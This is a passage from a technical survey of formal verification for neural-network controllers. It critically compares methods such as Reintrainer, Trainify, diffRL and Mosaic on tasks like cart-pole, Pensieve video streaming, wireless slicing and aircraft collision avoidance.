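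The change of rules may also explain some of Trainify's failures. Yang and colleagues say that Trainify cannot discourage particular actions, as the new rules for mountain car and cart-pole require. They do not explain how they presented Trainify's networks to the verifier. Those networks take the two ends of each interval as input, and only certain pairs of ends occur in practice. A query that let the ends vary freely would include boxes that Trainify never uses and could return a false counterexample.

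The results for Tora are the hardest to explain. Jin and colleagues proved that two of the four variables stay between −1.5 and 1.5 for a fixed number of steps, whether the controller was trained with Trainify or by ordinary training, with networks of the same sizes. Yang and colleagues report that controllers trained by either method break what appears to be the same rule. They print the safe range as [1.50, 1.50], but a minus sign is probably missing, because the system does not start at 1.50 and every controller would fail the rule as printed. Differences in training or in the number of steps could explain the conflict.

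Yang and colleagues also counted no violations while training on Tora with any method, so Reintrainer had nothing to penalise. It can also reward a controller for satisfying a rule, which may have helped, but the difference between the ordinary and Reintrainer controllers might equally be due to chance.

### Rewards, time and steps

After training, Yang and colleagues ran each controller for 100 episodes. Every method scored exactly 500 on cart-pole and −50 on Tora. The table gives the average reward on the other tasks (higher is better), with the standard deviation across episodes. Trainify used its original settings.

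| Task | Reintrainer | Trainify | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | −101.92 ± 7.36 | −103.81 ± 13.21 | −103.82 ± 9.37 |
| Pendulum | −132.88 ± 85.83 | −328.86 ± 189.71 | −142.90 ± 86.21 |
| B1 | −119.14 ± 0.99 | −122.00 ± 0.00 | −122.00 ± 0.00 |
| B2 | −20.77 ± 0.95 | −23.72 ± 0.69 | −20.85 ± 0.88 |

Yang and colleagues write that Reintrainer "significantly outperforms" the alternatives in all cases, which cannot be right for the two tasks where every method scored the same. Reintrainer's lead over ordinary training is 1.9 points on mountain car, or about two steps per trip, and 10 points on the pendulum. Both leads are well within one standard deviation. The lead on B2 is less than a tenth of a point. The difference is large compared with the spread only on B1. Even there, the spread is across episodes of the same controller, and a second round of training could produce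 a different result.

Reintrainer's largest lead is over Trainify on the pendulum, where Yang and colleagues reported rewards of −133 for Reintrainer and −329 for Trainify. However, Jin and colleagues reported −131 for Trainify on the same task. Their network had three layers of 128 neurons instead of layers of 300 and 400, and other settings may also have differed. Trainify's −329 may therefore be due more to how Yang and colleagues ran it than to the method.

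Training took the following times and numbers of simulated steps:

| Task | Reintrainer | Trainify | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 878 s; 100,000 steps | 443 s; 630,000 steps | 197 s; 120,000 steps |
| Cart-pole | 192 s; 75,000 | 153 s; 180,000 | 60 s; 40,000 |
| Pendulum | 809 s; 17,000 | 5,923 s; 800,000 | 150 s; 5,000 |
| B1 | 84 s; 38,000 | 304 s; 77,000 | 80 s; 38,000 |
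| B2 | 140 s; 48,000 | 25 s; 14,000 | 54 s; 24,000 |
| Tora, 3 × 100 | 491 s; 9,600 | 716 s; 140,000 | 33 s; 9,600 |
| Tora, 3 × 200 | 751 s; 9,600 | 797 s; 150,000 | 48 s; 9,600 |

Reintrainer took between 1.05 and 16 times as long as ordinary training. It used fewer steps than Trainify on every task except B2, which helps when each step requires moving a real machine. The two methods had mixed results on computing time. Yang and colleagues describe Trainify as only slightly faster on three tasks, but Trainify took about half as long as Reintrainer on mountain car and less than a fifth as long on B2.

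One of the step counts is probably wrong. The paper gives 5,000 steps for ordinary training on the pendulum, but in its list of settings, learning starts only after 10,000 steps. A network that had not started to learn is very unlikely to have scored −142.90.

### Which measurements help

To find out which parts of the method matter, Yang and colleagues trained pendulum controllers with different penalties, twenty times for each penalty. This experiment is more reliable than the main comparison because it averages over many training runs.

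Ordinary training scored −146.53 on average. A fixed penalty of 2 for every violation lowered this to −153.65, and a penalty based on the plain sum of distances scored −152.88. The combined distance with equal weights scored −148.61. Adding the sensitivity weights lowered the score to −151.94, and adding the gap as well raised it to −144.79.

The complete method thus beat ordinary training by 1.7 points, compared with 10 in the main experiment. If the reported spreads of 7 to 10 points are standard deviations between runs, the standard error of the 1.7-point difference is about 2.7 points, so the experiment provides no evidence that Reintrainer improves the reward. It provides fairly good evidence that the complete method reduces the reward less than a fixed penalty does, since that difference is 8.9 points, more than three standard errors.

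The drop from −148.61 to −151.94 is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign that the sensitivity weights help. Yang and colleagues blame the short training time. Learning starts after 10,000 steps and is complete by 17,000, so Reintrainer first measures the sensitivity of a network that has not learned anything. They suggest switching the weights off when training is this short.

The gap may also have improved the reward simply by making the penalties lighter, whether or not they followed the breakpoint. The standard pendulum task limits the torque to 2, and the rule limits it to 1, so the gap in the lower limit cannot exceed 1. The factor based on the gap therefore lies between 0.5 and 0.73, so adding it reduced every penalty by at least 27 per cent. A run with a constant factor of 0.6 would have tested this explanation.

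The experiment also does not show whether the gap or the sensitivity weights make a controller more likely to pass, which is what matters most for safety. Ordinary training already satisfied the pendulum rule in the main comparison, and Yang and colleagues do not report how often each version led to a proof.

### Penalties that cannot change the best policy

Yang and colleagues argue that their penalties do not change which policy is best. They rely on a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell from 1999 about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide learning. The theorem covers extra rewards of the form

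F = γψ(s′) − ψ(s)

where s is the current state, s′ is the next one, ψ is any function of the state, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Over a long run, the extra rewards cancel:

(γψ(s₁) − ψ(s₀)) + γ(γψ(s₂) − ψ(s₁)) + … = −ψ(s₀)

If ψ is bounded, the total depends only on the starting state. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policies don't change.

This helps preserve performance but is a problem for safety. Suppose a forbidden action earns 10 points and the best permitted action earns 9. An ordinary penalty of 2 points on the forbidden action would make the permitted action better. Shaping of the form above gives back any points it deducts, so the forbidden action stays ahead by one point, and a controller that learns the best policy still breaks the rule. If the theorem applied exactly, Reintrainer's penalties could secure a rule only where some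 optimal policy already obeyed it. When several policies are equally good, the penalties might still steer training towards one that obeys the rule.

However, the theorem applies only approximately. Yang and colleagues drop one term from their formula because it is usually small. They also treat the penalty as a function of the state, although it depends on whether the controller's action breaks the rule. For the pendulum, they skip the step that turns penalties into differences, because the rule covers a single decision. The same reasoning would apply to mountain car and cart-pole. Without that step, the penalty is an ordinary one, which can change the best policy and therefore reduce reward.

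Enforcing the rules may have reduced performance so little in these tasks because the rules hardly conflict with the goals. A car already moving right at speed gains little by accelerating left. A rule that forbade the fastest way up the hill would be a better test. The final proofs hold either way, since the verifier checks the finished network regardless of how it was trained, but training is not guaranteed to produce a network that passes.

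### Measuring how much of the region fails

Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also replace yes-or-no feedback with a number, but theirs is the size of the region in which the controller breaks a safety property. They calculate this violation value and use it as the penalty. Many safe-training methods instead assign a penalty of 1 to an unsafe state and 0 to any other, so the controller has to enter many unsafe states before it learns to avoid them.

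The violation value depends on how widespread failures are, while the gap depends only on the worst failure. For distances from 0 to 3 m, the braking network's rule requires a force of at least 3. The network breaks this rule on a third of the range, and the gap in force is 1. If training confined the failures to distances below 0.1 m but left the force at 0 m unchanged, the failing share would fall to 3 per cent and the gap would still be 1. If training instead raised the lowest force to 2.9, the gap would fall to 0.1, but the network might still break the rule on a third of the range.

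Calculating the exact size of the failing region is too slow to do throughout training, so Marzari and colleagues estimate it from samples and give probabilistic guarantees. For example, if 1,000 distances chosen at random all satisfy the rule, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the rule fails on less than 0.3 per cent of the range. Sampling is quick enough to repeat often, but it can't rule out failures in the remaining 0.3 per cent, so a controller that must never fail still needs a full check at the end.

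Marzari and colleagues report fewer unsafe states and better performance than existing methods, on standard benchmarks and in navigation with real robots. The robots make this a broader test than Reintrainer's six simulated tasks. But their method aims to reduce the number of unsafe states, which is a weaker result than proving that a rule always holds, as Reintrainer aims to do.

Reintrainer's user also has to supply every property in advance. An earlier paper, *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023), took its properties from knowledge of the task. In *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023) object to writing properties by hand and instead collect them during training, which Reintrainer does not do.

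### Later work

Yang and colleagues posted the Reintrainer paper as a preprint in October 2024 and revised it in February 2025. No peer-reviewed version or replication seems to have appeared since. Trainify was peer-reviewed, and *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training* (2025), which shares an author with the Trainify paper, extends training on boxes to controllers that choose their actions at random.

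Other researchers have connected training and verification more tightly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance* (2025), Zhao, Ren and colleagues start with a controller that already performs well, then alternate between training it and verifying a barrier. Zhu and colleagues used the same kind of function to prove their shield safe, but here the barrier is a neural network.

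Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the quantity it minimises. For the braking network on distances from 1 to 3 m, interval arithmetic guarantees a force of only 1 where the rule requires 3. Certified training would treat the shortfall of 2 as an error and adjust the weights to reduce it. Reintrainer's breakpoint affects the weights much less directly, through a factor in the reward. Certified training also makes the later proof easier, because it tends to produce networks with tight verifier bounds. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that a quadrotor controller trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

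Another approach leaves training unchanged and repairs the controller afterwards. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) presents ReachECO, a method for controllers that, like Trainify's, act on abstract states. It calculates which states the controller and its surroundings can reach together, derives constraints on the controller's future behaviour, and changes the controller to meet them. The repaired controller is meant to pass closed-loop verification over many steps, a stronger requirement than the one-decision rules Reintrainer had to satisfy in three of its six tasks.

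## Video streaming and wireless control: properties over ranges of states

Most of the rules so far compare a controller's output with a fixed number or a fixed action. Engineers also have expectations about how one output should compare with another, for example that a faster connection should never lead to worse video. A verifier can check such a rule by running the same neural network on two related inputs. Researchers have tried this on a video controller called Pensieve, a controller for mobile networks, and a version of Aurora.

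### How Pensieve picks a bitrate

A streaming server splits each video into chunks of about four seconds and stores each chunk at six bitrates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second (kbps). Before each download, Pensieve picks the bitrate of the next chunk. A chunk with a higher bitrate looks better but takes longer to download, and playback stops if the buffer of downloaded video runs empty. Viewers also dislike frequent changes in quality.

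Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, trained the network in a simulator that simulates 100 hours of video in ten minutes. They report that Pensieve scored 12 to 25 per cent higher on average than the best existing method, on measures that combine these aims.

The network has 25 inputs: the last bitrate, the throughput (download speed) and download time for each of the last eight chunks, the amount of video in the buffer, the number of chunks left, and the sizes of the six versions of the next chunk. The network gives each bitrate a score, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities. Pensieve then picks a bitrate at random according to these probabilities.

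### An exact map of the decisions

Dethise, Canini and Narodytska analysed a trained Pensieve network with about 110,000 parameters in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*. They wrote it as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For the unit ReLU(2 − d) in the braking network, with output y, the constraints would be

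y − s = 2 − d, with y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, and either y = 0 or s = 0

A binary variable determines which of y and s is zero. The team left out the nonlinear final step that produces probabilities because it never changes which bitrate ranks highest.

The team drew two maps of the policy, one for a last bitrate of 300 kbps and one for 750 kbps. In each, they varied the buffer and the throughput and fixed the remaining inputs at average values. The solver listed every combination of ReLU phases that can occur on that plane, and each combination gives an area with exact edges.

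In one region of the maps, Pensieve keeps whichever of the two bitrates it used last, which avoids rapid switching. Elsewhere, the last bitrate makes no difference. With six seconds of video in the buffer and a throughput below 1,250 kbps, Pensieve picks 300 kbps on both maps. At a throughput of 1,200 kbps, a four-second chunk encoded at 300 kbps downloads in one second, so the buffer refills quickly. Both behaviours are sensible, but the maps cover only two slices of a 25-dimensional space.

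Earlier studies, including the one on Metis, had found that Pensieve hardly ever chose certain bitrates, even when conditions seemed ideal for them. Dethise and colleagues used the solver to prove that 1,200 kbps never gets the highest score if the last four throughput measurements were all 1,200 kbps, whatever the other inputs are. In their introduction, they make the stronger claim that no input gives this bitrate the highest score, but the result they describe depends on those four measurements. Pensieve still picks 1,200 kbps occasionally because it chooses at random, but it would never do so under these conditions if it always took the highest-scoring bitrate.

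They also looked for the smallest change in the inputs that alters the highest-ranked bitrate, letting each input move by the same share of its range and finding that share to a precision of 0.001. This amounts to a counterfactual breakpoint search, published three years before Reinfier. For a steady connection, the breakpoint was 8.1 per cent when every input could move and 28.8 per cent when only the throughputs could. For a borderline state from the test data, the corresponding figures were 4.2 and 8.5 per cent. Each search took between 16 seconds and about nine minutes. The results apply only to those two starting states.

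### How little a hand-picked point covers

Zangooei and colleagues use the term "point property" for a rule about one fixed state and its immediate surroundings. Such a rule covers very little of the input space when there are many inputs. If each of Pensieve's 25 inputs may vary by 1 per cent of its range in either direction, the resulting box is 2 per cent wide in every dimension and fills 0.02²⁵ of the space, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. Even a billion such boxes would cover almost none of it. Someone also has to choose which points to check, and reinforcement learning provides no list of correct actions to guide the choice.

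Earlier tools for such controllers could check more than point properties, contrary to what Zangooei and colleagues write. whiRL's rules for Aurora covered ranges of delay and loss, and the proof about 1,200 kbps left most inputs free. But in both cases the engineer fixed the action in advance, such as "slow down" or "not 1,200 kbps". The new framework, diffRL, compares the actions in two states when neither the states nor the actions are known beforehand.

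### Running two copies of the network

Let π(x) be the controller's action in state x. A symbolic property in diffRL has the form

for every x in X and every s with lᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ uᵢ: f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ δ

X is the range of states under study and s is a change to the inputs, with limits lᵢ and uᵢ for input i. The function f measures the difference between the two actions, and δ is the tolerance.

The robustness rule from the first section now applies around every state in X instead of a single one:

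if −ε ≤ sᵢ ≤ ε for every i, then |π(x) − π(x + s)| ≤ δ

For monotonicity, one input rises while the others stay the same. If the action should rise with input i, or at least not fall, the rule is

if 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ ε and every other sⱼ = 0, then π(x) − π(x + s) ≤ δ

The paper prints this difference the other way round, which would limit how far the action can rise.

The braking network should never brake harder as the distance grows, so the matching rule is N(d + s) − N(d) ≤ δ. With δ = 0 and steps of up to half a metre, a verifier could return the counterexample d = 0.5 and s = 0.5, where the braking force rises from 2.5 to 3. This exposes the fault at short distances without anyone choosing a threshold.

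The tolerance can hide the same fault. With steps of at most 0.01 m and a tolerance of 0.05, the rule holds everywhere because the force never rises by more than 0.01 in one step, even though it doubles between 0 and 2 m. If the tolerance δ is 0, short steps are enough, because steps that never raise the force cannot raise it overall. With a larger tolerance, the query detects sudden jumps but can miss a steady trend in the wrong direction.

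Another difficulty is that controllers like Pensieve choose from a list. diffRL assumes that the controller always takes the action with the highest score, and verifiers do not handle "the highest of six" well when the winner is unknown. The tool therefore lists every pair of actions that would break the rule and runs one query for each pair (i, j):

are there x and s such that i has the highest score in x and j has the highest score in x + s?

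With i and j fixed, both conditions are inequalities between scores. If the forbidden change is a drop of three or more of Pensieve's six quality levels, there are six such pairs to check. The rule is proven if none of them is possible. Otherwise, the query for a possible pair returns two concrete states that violate the rule. Checking each pair separately introduces no approximation, but every query must include two copies of the network.

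### Three controllers and nine rules

The wireless controller is CMARS, which Zangooei, Golkarifard and colleagues describe in *Flexible RAN Slicing in Open RAN with Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. It divides radio capacity among the slices of a mobile network. Each slice has its own decision-maker, which picks how many blocks of capacity the slice receives in the next time window. The goal is to use as few blocks as possible while meeting each slice's service agreement. In simulations with a varying number of slices, CMARS used 19 per cent fewer resources and had 8 per cent fewer violations of the agreements than earlier learned methods.

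The diffRL experiments used these networks and comparative rules, plus a robustness rule for each controller:

| Controller | Inputs | Hidden layers | Output | Comparative rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 25 | six groups of 64 or 128 neurons side by side, then 64 or 128 more | one of 6 bitrates | higher throughput, or a fuller buffer, should not lower the bitrate |
| CMARS | 19 | two or three layers of 32 | one of 15 or 30 amounts | more demand from other slices should not raise the allocation; a worse signal should not lower it |
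| Aurora | 9 | three layers of 128 | change of rate | more delivered packets, or a lower latency ratio, should not turn a speed-up into a slow-down |

This Aurora is larger than the one in earlier studies but uses only the last three observations instead of ten.

Each input could change by at most 0.01. The tolerances were generous, since a query counted as a violation only if the action moved by at least 3 of Pensieve's 6 levels, 8 of 15 blocks, or 16 of 30 blocks. A Pensieve network that dropped from 4,300 to 1,850 kbps because the throughput had risen slightly would pass.

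Zangooei and colleagues compared three verifiers and gave each 600 seconds per query. Marabou splits on ReLU phases. Gurobi solves mixed-integer programs, as Dethise and colleagues' solver does. Alpha-beta-CROWN combines quickly computed bounds with branching. Marabou could not run on Pensieve because it does not support how that network groups its inputs.

### Every CMARS network breaks every rule

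The table shows Zangooei and colleagues' totals for CMARS, summed over its three rules. Each cell gives the numbers of queries proven, falsified and timed out.

| CMARS network | Queries | Marabou | Gurobi | Alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 15 amounts | 112 | 23 / 27 / 62 | 84 / 28 / 0 | 68 / 19 / 25 |
| 2 layers, 30 amounts | 420 | 238 / 3 / 168 | 416 / 4 / 0 | 416 / 4 / 0 |
| 3 layers, 15 amounts | 112 | 0 / 80 / 32 | 0 / 50 / 62 | 0 / 31 / 81 |
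| 3 layers, 30 amounts | 420 | 337 / 6 / 77 | 377 / 6 / 37 | 372 / 4 / 44 |

Marabou's counts for the second network are 11 short of 420, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Each proven query rules out only one pair of actions, so a rule holds only if all its queries are proven. Gurobi falsified at least one query for every rule on every network, so none of the four networks satisfies any of its three rules. Zangooei and colleagues describe the 30-amount networks as mostly reliable, with 416 of 420 queries proven in one case. That share can also be high because a network never uses some amounts. For example, a network that never allocated exactly 25 blocks would automatically pass every query involving 25 blocks.

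Some of the robustness queries duplicate each other. If a small change takes the controller from 3 blocks to 29, undoing the change takes it from 29 back to 3. The pairs (3, 29) and (29, 3) should therefore get the same verdict, except perhaps at the very edge of the input range. Marabou falsified an odd number of robustness queries (41) on the three-layer, 15-amount network, so it probably missed the reverse of a violation it had found. Running one query from each pair and copying the verdict would nearly halve the work.

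The jump from 3 to 29 blocks is a real counterexample from the two-layer network with 30 amounts. A change of only 0.001 in the inputs causes it when there is little traffic and few devices are active. In another counterexample, from the two-layer network with 15 amounts, the queues are half full and the allocation falls from 9 blocks to 1. The score for 9 blocks drops from 0.705 to −0.018, so the change in allocation was not the result of a near-tie. Such jumps are possible because the network scores each amount separately, and nothing in its structure makes neighbouring amounts get similar scores.

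### Coverage of each input and coverage of the space

For Pensieve and Aurora, the team also varied how much of each input's range the queries covered. At 80 per cent coverage, they cut off the lowest and highest tenth of every range. For Aurora, all three verifiers proved all three rules at 70 per cent. At 100 per cent, Gurobi falsified all three rules and the other two verifiers timed out.

The percentages apply to each input separately. With nine inputs, 70 per cent of every range covers about 4 per cent of the input space (0.7⁹). If the cuts remove both ends of every range, as they do for Pensieve, Aurora's proofs leave out important states such as perfect connections, where every packet arrives and the delay is at its minimum.

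The violations show that, after some histories, a tiny improvement in delivery or delay can make Aurora much more likely to slow down. This version of Aurora draws its change of rate at random around the network's output, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A query counts as a violation only if the output falls from at least 0.25 to at most −0.25. The chance that Aurora speeds up in the first state and slows down in the second is therefore at least 0.69², or 48 per cent, rather than the "about 40%" in the paper.

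For Pensieve, the verifiers settled most queries at 60 to 80 per cent coverage, but more queries timed out as coverage rose. At full coverage, they proved 2 buffer-rule queries for the fully trained larger network, falsified 1 and left 3 undecided. For robustness, they proved 4, falsified 2 and left 6 undecided. The network therefore breaks both rules somewhere in the full range. The queries at 80 per cent coverage leave out the states where the buffer is nearly empty, which is when the buffer rule matters most.

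Some counterexamples for Pensieve may describe states that cannot occur. Throughput is a chunk's size divided by its download time, but the throughput query raises one throughput input while holding the download times fixed. As with whiRL, this makes a counterexample weaker evidence of a fault, but a proof still holds because it covers every state in the range. Zangooei and colleagues suggest narrowing the input range when a counterexample looks unrealistic.

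### What makes a network hard to check

The two Pensieve networks earned almost the same reward during training, although one has 103,174 parameters and the other 27,142. On the throughput rule, the smaller network had about 45 per cent fewer timeouts. Zangooei and colleagues conclude that engineers should prefer compact networks when performance does not suffer. The advantage is less clear for their other rules. At 80 per cent coverage, 3 of 6 buffer queries and 8 of 12 robustness queries remained undecided for the fully trained smaller network, compared with 2 and 4 for the larger one.

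Network size does not explain the CMARS results either. Gurobi timed out on 55 per cent of queries for the three-layer network with 15 amounts, but on only 9 per cent for the slightly larger one with 30, so what the network has learned evidently matters as well. The 15-amount network had more violations with three layers than with two, so extra depth did not make it safer. The paper reports no repeated training runs, and a second run could have given different results.

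To follow the effect of training, the team saved each Pensieve network at six points between 0 and 150,000 steps. The larger network broke the throughput rule more often early in training. A few violations remained at the end, and some queries proven at one point were falsified at a later one. A proof applies only to the weights that were checked, so any further training requires a new check. Later networks could also be harder to verify, which Zangooei and colleagues attribute to more complicated decision boundaries.

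No verifier was best throughout. Gurobi settled every query for the two-layer CMARS networks, while Marabou found the most violations in the three-layer network with 15 amounts. In about 60 per cent of the settled throughput queries for the larger Pensieve network, and about 35 per cent for the smaller one, one verifier found the answer and the other timed out. The paper gives run times only as plots, which show large differences between verifiers on the same queries. It lists an ordinary server processor, which may have put alpha-beta-CROWN at a disadvantage because that tool is designed to compute many bounds in parallel.

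### A direction without a threshold

A monotonicity query checks whether better conditions can ever lead to a more cautious action, or worse conditions to a less cautious one. Unlike the intuitiveness test on Aurora, which no controller could fail, this query can expose a controller that reacts the wrong way. It also doesn't require stepping through thresholds. However, it doesn't test whether the controller performs well, since, as Zangooei and colleagues point out, a network that always chose the same action would pass.

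The query also does not return a threshold, such as the breakpoint 50.11, that marks where a guarantee begins. When a monotonicity rule is falsified, the query returns one pair of states, which does not show how far the problem extends.

The two methods could be combined, because a symbolic property becomes a nested template when one of its numbers is made a parameter. Raising the tolerance δ relaxes the property, so a breakpoint search on δ would find the largest wrong-way change the network can make. For the braking network with steps of up to half a metre, that breakpoint is 0.5. Coverage could also be the parameter, since raising it only adds states. Aurora's verdicts change somewhere between 70 and 100 per cent coverage, and five more queries per rule would locate each change to within one percentage point, if none timed out.

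## Aircraft and robots: mapping every safe and unsafe region

Breakpoint search usually describes a controller one number at a time. When a rule depends on several quantities at once, the boundary between safe and unsafe states is a curve or a surface, and engineers need a map of the states on each side. Researchers have drawn such maps for controllers that keep aircraft apart or steer robots around obstacles.

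For the braking network, suppose the required force equals the car's speed v in suitable units. The network then brakes hard enough between 0 and 4 m at a speed of 2, between 1 and 3 m at a speed of 3, and only at exactly 2 m at a speed of 4. At higher speeds it never brakes hard enough. A search at one speed finds the two ends of one range. Plotting these ends for every speed gives the whole boundary, which is shaped like a tent.

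The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs for which the network produces one of those outputs. For the braking network, the preimage of "a force of at least 3" is the range from 1 to 3 m. Mapping a controller's unsafe states means finding the preimage of the outputs that the rule forbids.

### Aircraft networks fitted to a table

The developers of ACAS Xu modelled encounters between aircraft as a decision problem and computed the best advisory for each situation in advance. The table of advisories took more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory in certified aircraft hardware, so engineers fitted neural networks to it. The final set of 45 networks needs less than 3 megabytes. These networks did not come from reinforcement learning, unlike the aircraft, cruise-control, airship and robot controllers that several later teams trained for their own studies. Those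 controllers all learned by trial and error, with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO).

Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the two speeds. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left, and strong right. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

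In 2017, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten open-loop properties of the system, which developers had already tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Two properties require that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead. Reluplex proved both for 42 networks, one in about 8 hours and the other in about 3.5. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours and timed out on four others.

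Two properties failed. The first required a network that had last advised a weak left turn to either repeat that advice or report "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation was large. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input on which the network did neither. The counterexample confirmed a discrepancy with the table that had also appeared in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network. The second property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option when the intruder is far away, failed on 35 networks. The team considered this acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice.

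Katz and colleagues also looked for the largest disturbance that leaves the advisory unchanged at five chosen inputs. At two of them, the advisory provably stays the same for disturbances up to 0.025 but can change at 0.05. At the other three, it stays the same up to 0.1, the largest disturbance tried. These are one-parameter breakpoints, and each describes only the area around a single input. Larger disturbances could take much longer to verify. At one input, the proof took 6 seconds for a disturbance of 0.01 and four hours for 0.1.

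### 23 million cubes

A team at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) set out to cover a whole state space in a simpler setting. The laboratory had earlier built fallback controllers that take over from the main controller in an emergency. But *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) explains that the two controllers can interfere with each other and delay progress towards the goal. The team therefore wanted a direct guarantee for the learned controller.

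*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, describes a two-dimensional game in which two aircraft fly towards each other at the same constant horizontal speed. At each step, both choose a vertical acceleration. The intruder tries to hit the defender, which has to escape while changing altitude as little as possible. The defender can accelerate by up to 0.2 units and the intruder by up to 0.15. The defender's network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons and uses a piecewise-linear version of the hyperbolic tangent, so a solver for linear constraints can handle it.

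The team sorted the states by how much the next decision matters:

- **Safeable:** whatever the aircraft does now, it can still escape at the next step.
- **Critical:** it can still escape at the next step, but only if it acts correctly now.
- **Unsafe:** no action now guarantees an escape at the next step.
- **Fail:** a collision is happening or unavoidable.

An aircraft in a safeable state must pass through a critical state before it can reach an unsafe one. If the network acts correctly in every critical state, an aircraft that starts in a safeable state therefore never collides, however long the game lasts. Checking single decisions is enough to prove this, because the classification already accounts for the worst the intruder can do.

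Genin and colleagues divided the space of relative altitude, relative vertical speed and time to horizontal conflict into 23.2 million cubes. Only 185,000 of them (0.8 per cent) could contain critical states, so Z3 had to check only those. It proved 21,400 cubes safe. Over 90 per cent of the rest, more than 147,000 cubes, contained a counterexample, a state where the network failed the check.

These counts may overstate how unsafe the controller is. A whole cube fails if it contains a single bad state. The team also replaced the curved limits on safe acceleration with cautious constant values in each cube, so some counterexamples may break only the approximate limit. In a random sample of encounters, 9.9 per cent entered a critical cube, and the rest cannot have ended in a collision if they began in safeable states. An intruder that looked for the network's weaknesses could enter critical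 cubes far more often. The study gave no overall guarantee of safety, but it narrowed the possible failures to 0.7 per cent of the cubes.

### A guarantee without a time limit

The APL team's argument depends on knowing which accelerations are safe in each state. Teuber and colleagues get this knowledge from existing proofs in control theory. Their method, VerSAILLE, checks a network against a control envelope, which is a strategy already proven safe for unlimited time. The envelope may allow several actions in the same state. Its proof uses differential dynamic logic, which can describe both a program's decisions and the continuous motion between them.

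One of their examples is a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. Let p be the gap, w the speed at which the gap is closing, and B the strongest possible braking. The car needs a distance of w²/2B to stop the gap from closing, which gives the invariant

p > 0 and w² ≤ 2Bp

The controller makes a new decision at least every T seconds. The envelope always allows full braking. It allows a weaker braking b if the car would still have enough room afterwards:

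2B(p − Tw + ½T²b) > (w − Tb)²

A further condition rules out a collision in the time between two decisions. In the experiments, B was 100 and T was 0.1. With a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, the car needs a distance of 3.125, so it is still safe. If it did not brake for 0.1 seconds, the gap would shrink to 2.5, which is too short. At this gap, the formula allows only braking when the closing speed is above about 21.6.

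The verifier then looks for a state within the invariant where the network breaks these limits. The query contains one copy of the network and no model of the motion, so it avoids the over-estimates that accumulate in a closed-loop check.

### Listing the regions that fail

Most neural network verifiers cannot answer this query directly, because it contains squares and they accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues' second method, Mosaic, gets around this in four steps:

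1. Enclose each curved condition between straight pieces.
2. Cut the input space into parts that do not overlap, each with its own linear conditions.
3. Run an existing verifier, nnenum, on each part to find every region that might contain a violation and on which the network is a single linear formula.
4. In each such region, use Z3 to test the original curved condition, and discard the region if only the approximation failed.

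The last step is practical because the network has become a linear formula, so Z3 works with only the few input variables. The second step avoids much repeated work. For one aircraft network, expanding the rule in the ordinary way could have produced 39 trillion cases, which Mosaic reduced to about 19,000 queries. Mosaic produces either a proof or a complete list of failing regions, each of which contains at least one real violation and may also contain safe states.

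For the cruise control, the team trained two networks, the larger with four layers of 64 ReLU units. Mosaic found it unsafe on about 3 per cent of its inputs and listed the failing regions in 87 seconds. Near the state in the example above, with a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, a wrong decision led to a crash. When the team tried the APL group's technique on the same network, Z3 had not finished after 50 hours.

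The team also used the list of failing regions to retrain the network, starting about 13 per cent of the runs inside those regions. After two rounds, Mosaic proved the network safe everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 with almost equal speeds, where an emergency brake can take over. Reintrainer can use its breakpoint to make a penalty heavier or lighter, but with a list of failing regions an engineer can also see where the controller needs more training.

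On this task, the best of four closed-loop tools took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.009 per cent of the states, and only for a tenth of a second of operation. Mosaic took 124 seconds to cover all the states, with no limit on operating time. These times exclude the work of designing an envelope and proving it safe, which VerSAILLE requires but the closed-loop tools do not.

The largest test used networks for vertical collision avoidance (VCAS), which tell a pilot to climb or descend. Each has 270 ReLU units. Teuber and colleagues do not describe how the developers trained them, but they mention such networks as an efficient way to encode complex strategies, which suggests fitting to a table, as with ACAS Xu. The envelope came from an earlier proof about the aircraft system. The team checked the networks for eight previous advisories, for intruders in level flight up to 8,000 feet above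 or below and 6 to 40 seconds away:

| Previous advisory | Verdict | Total time (hours) | First counterexample (hours) | Failing regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | – | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 0.04 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 0.08 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 or more | unsafe | 4.05 | 0.97 | 5,360 |
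| Strengthen climb to 1,500 or more | unsafe | 4.89 | 0.36 | 11,323 |
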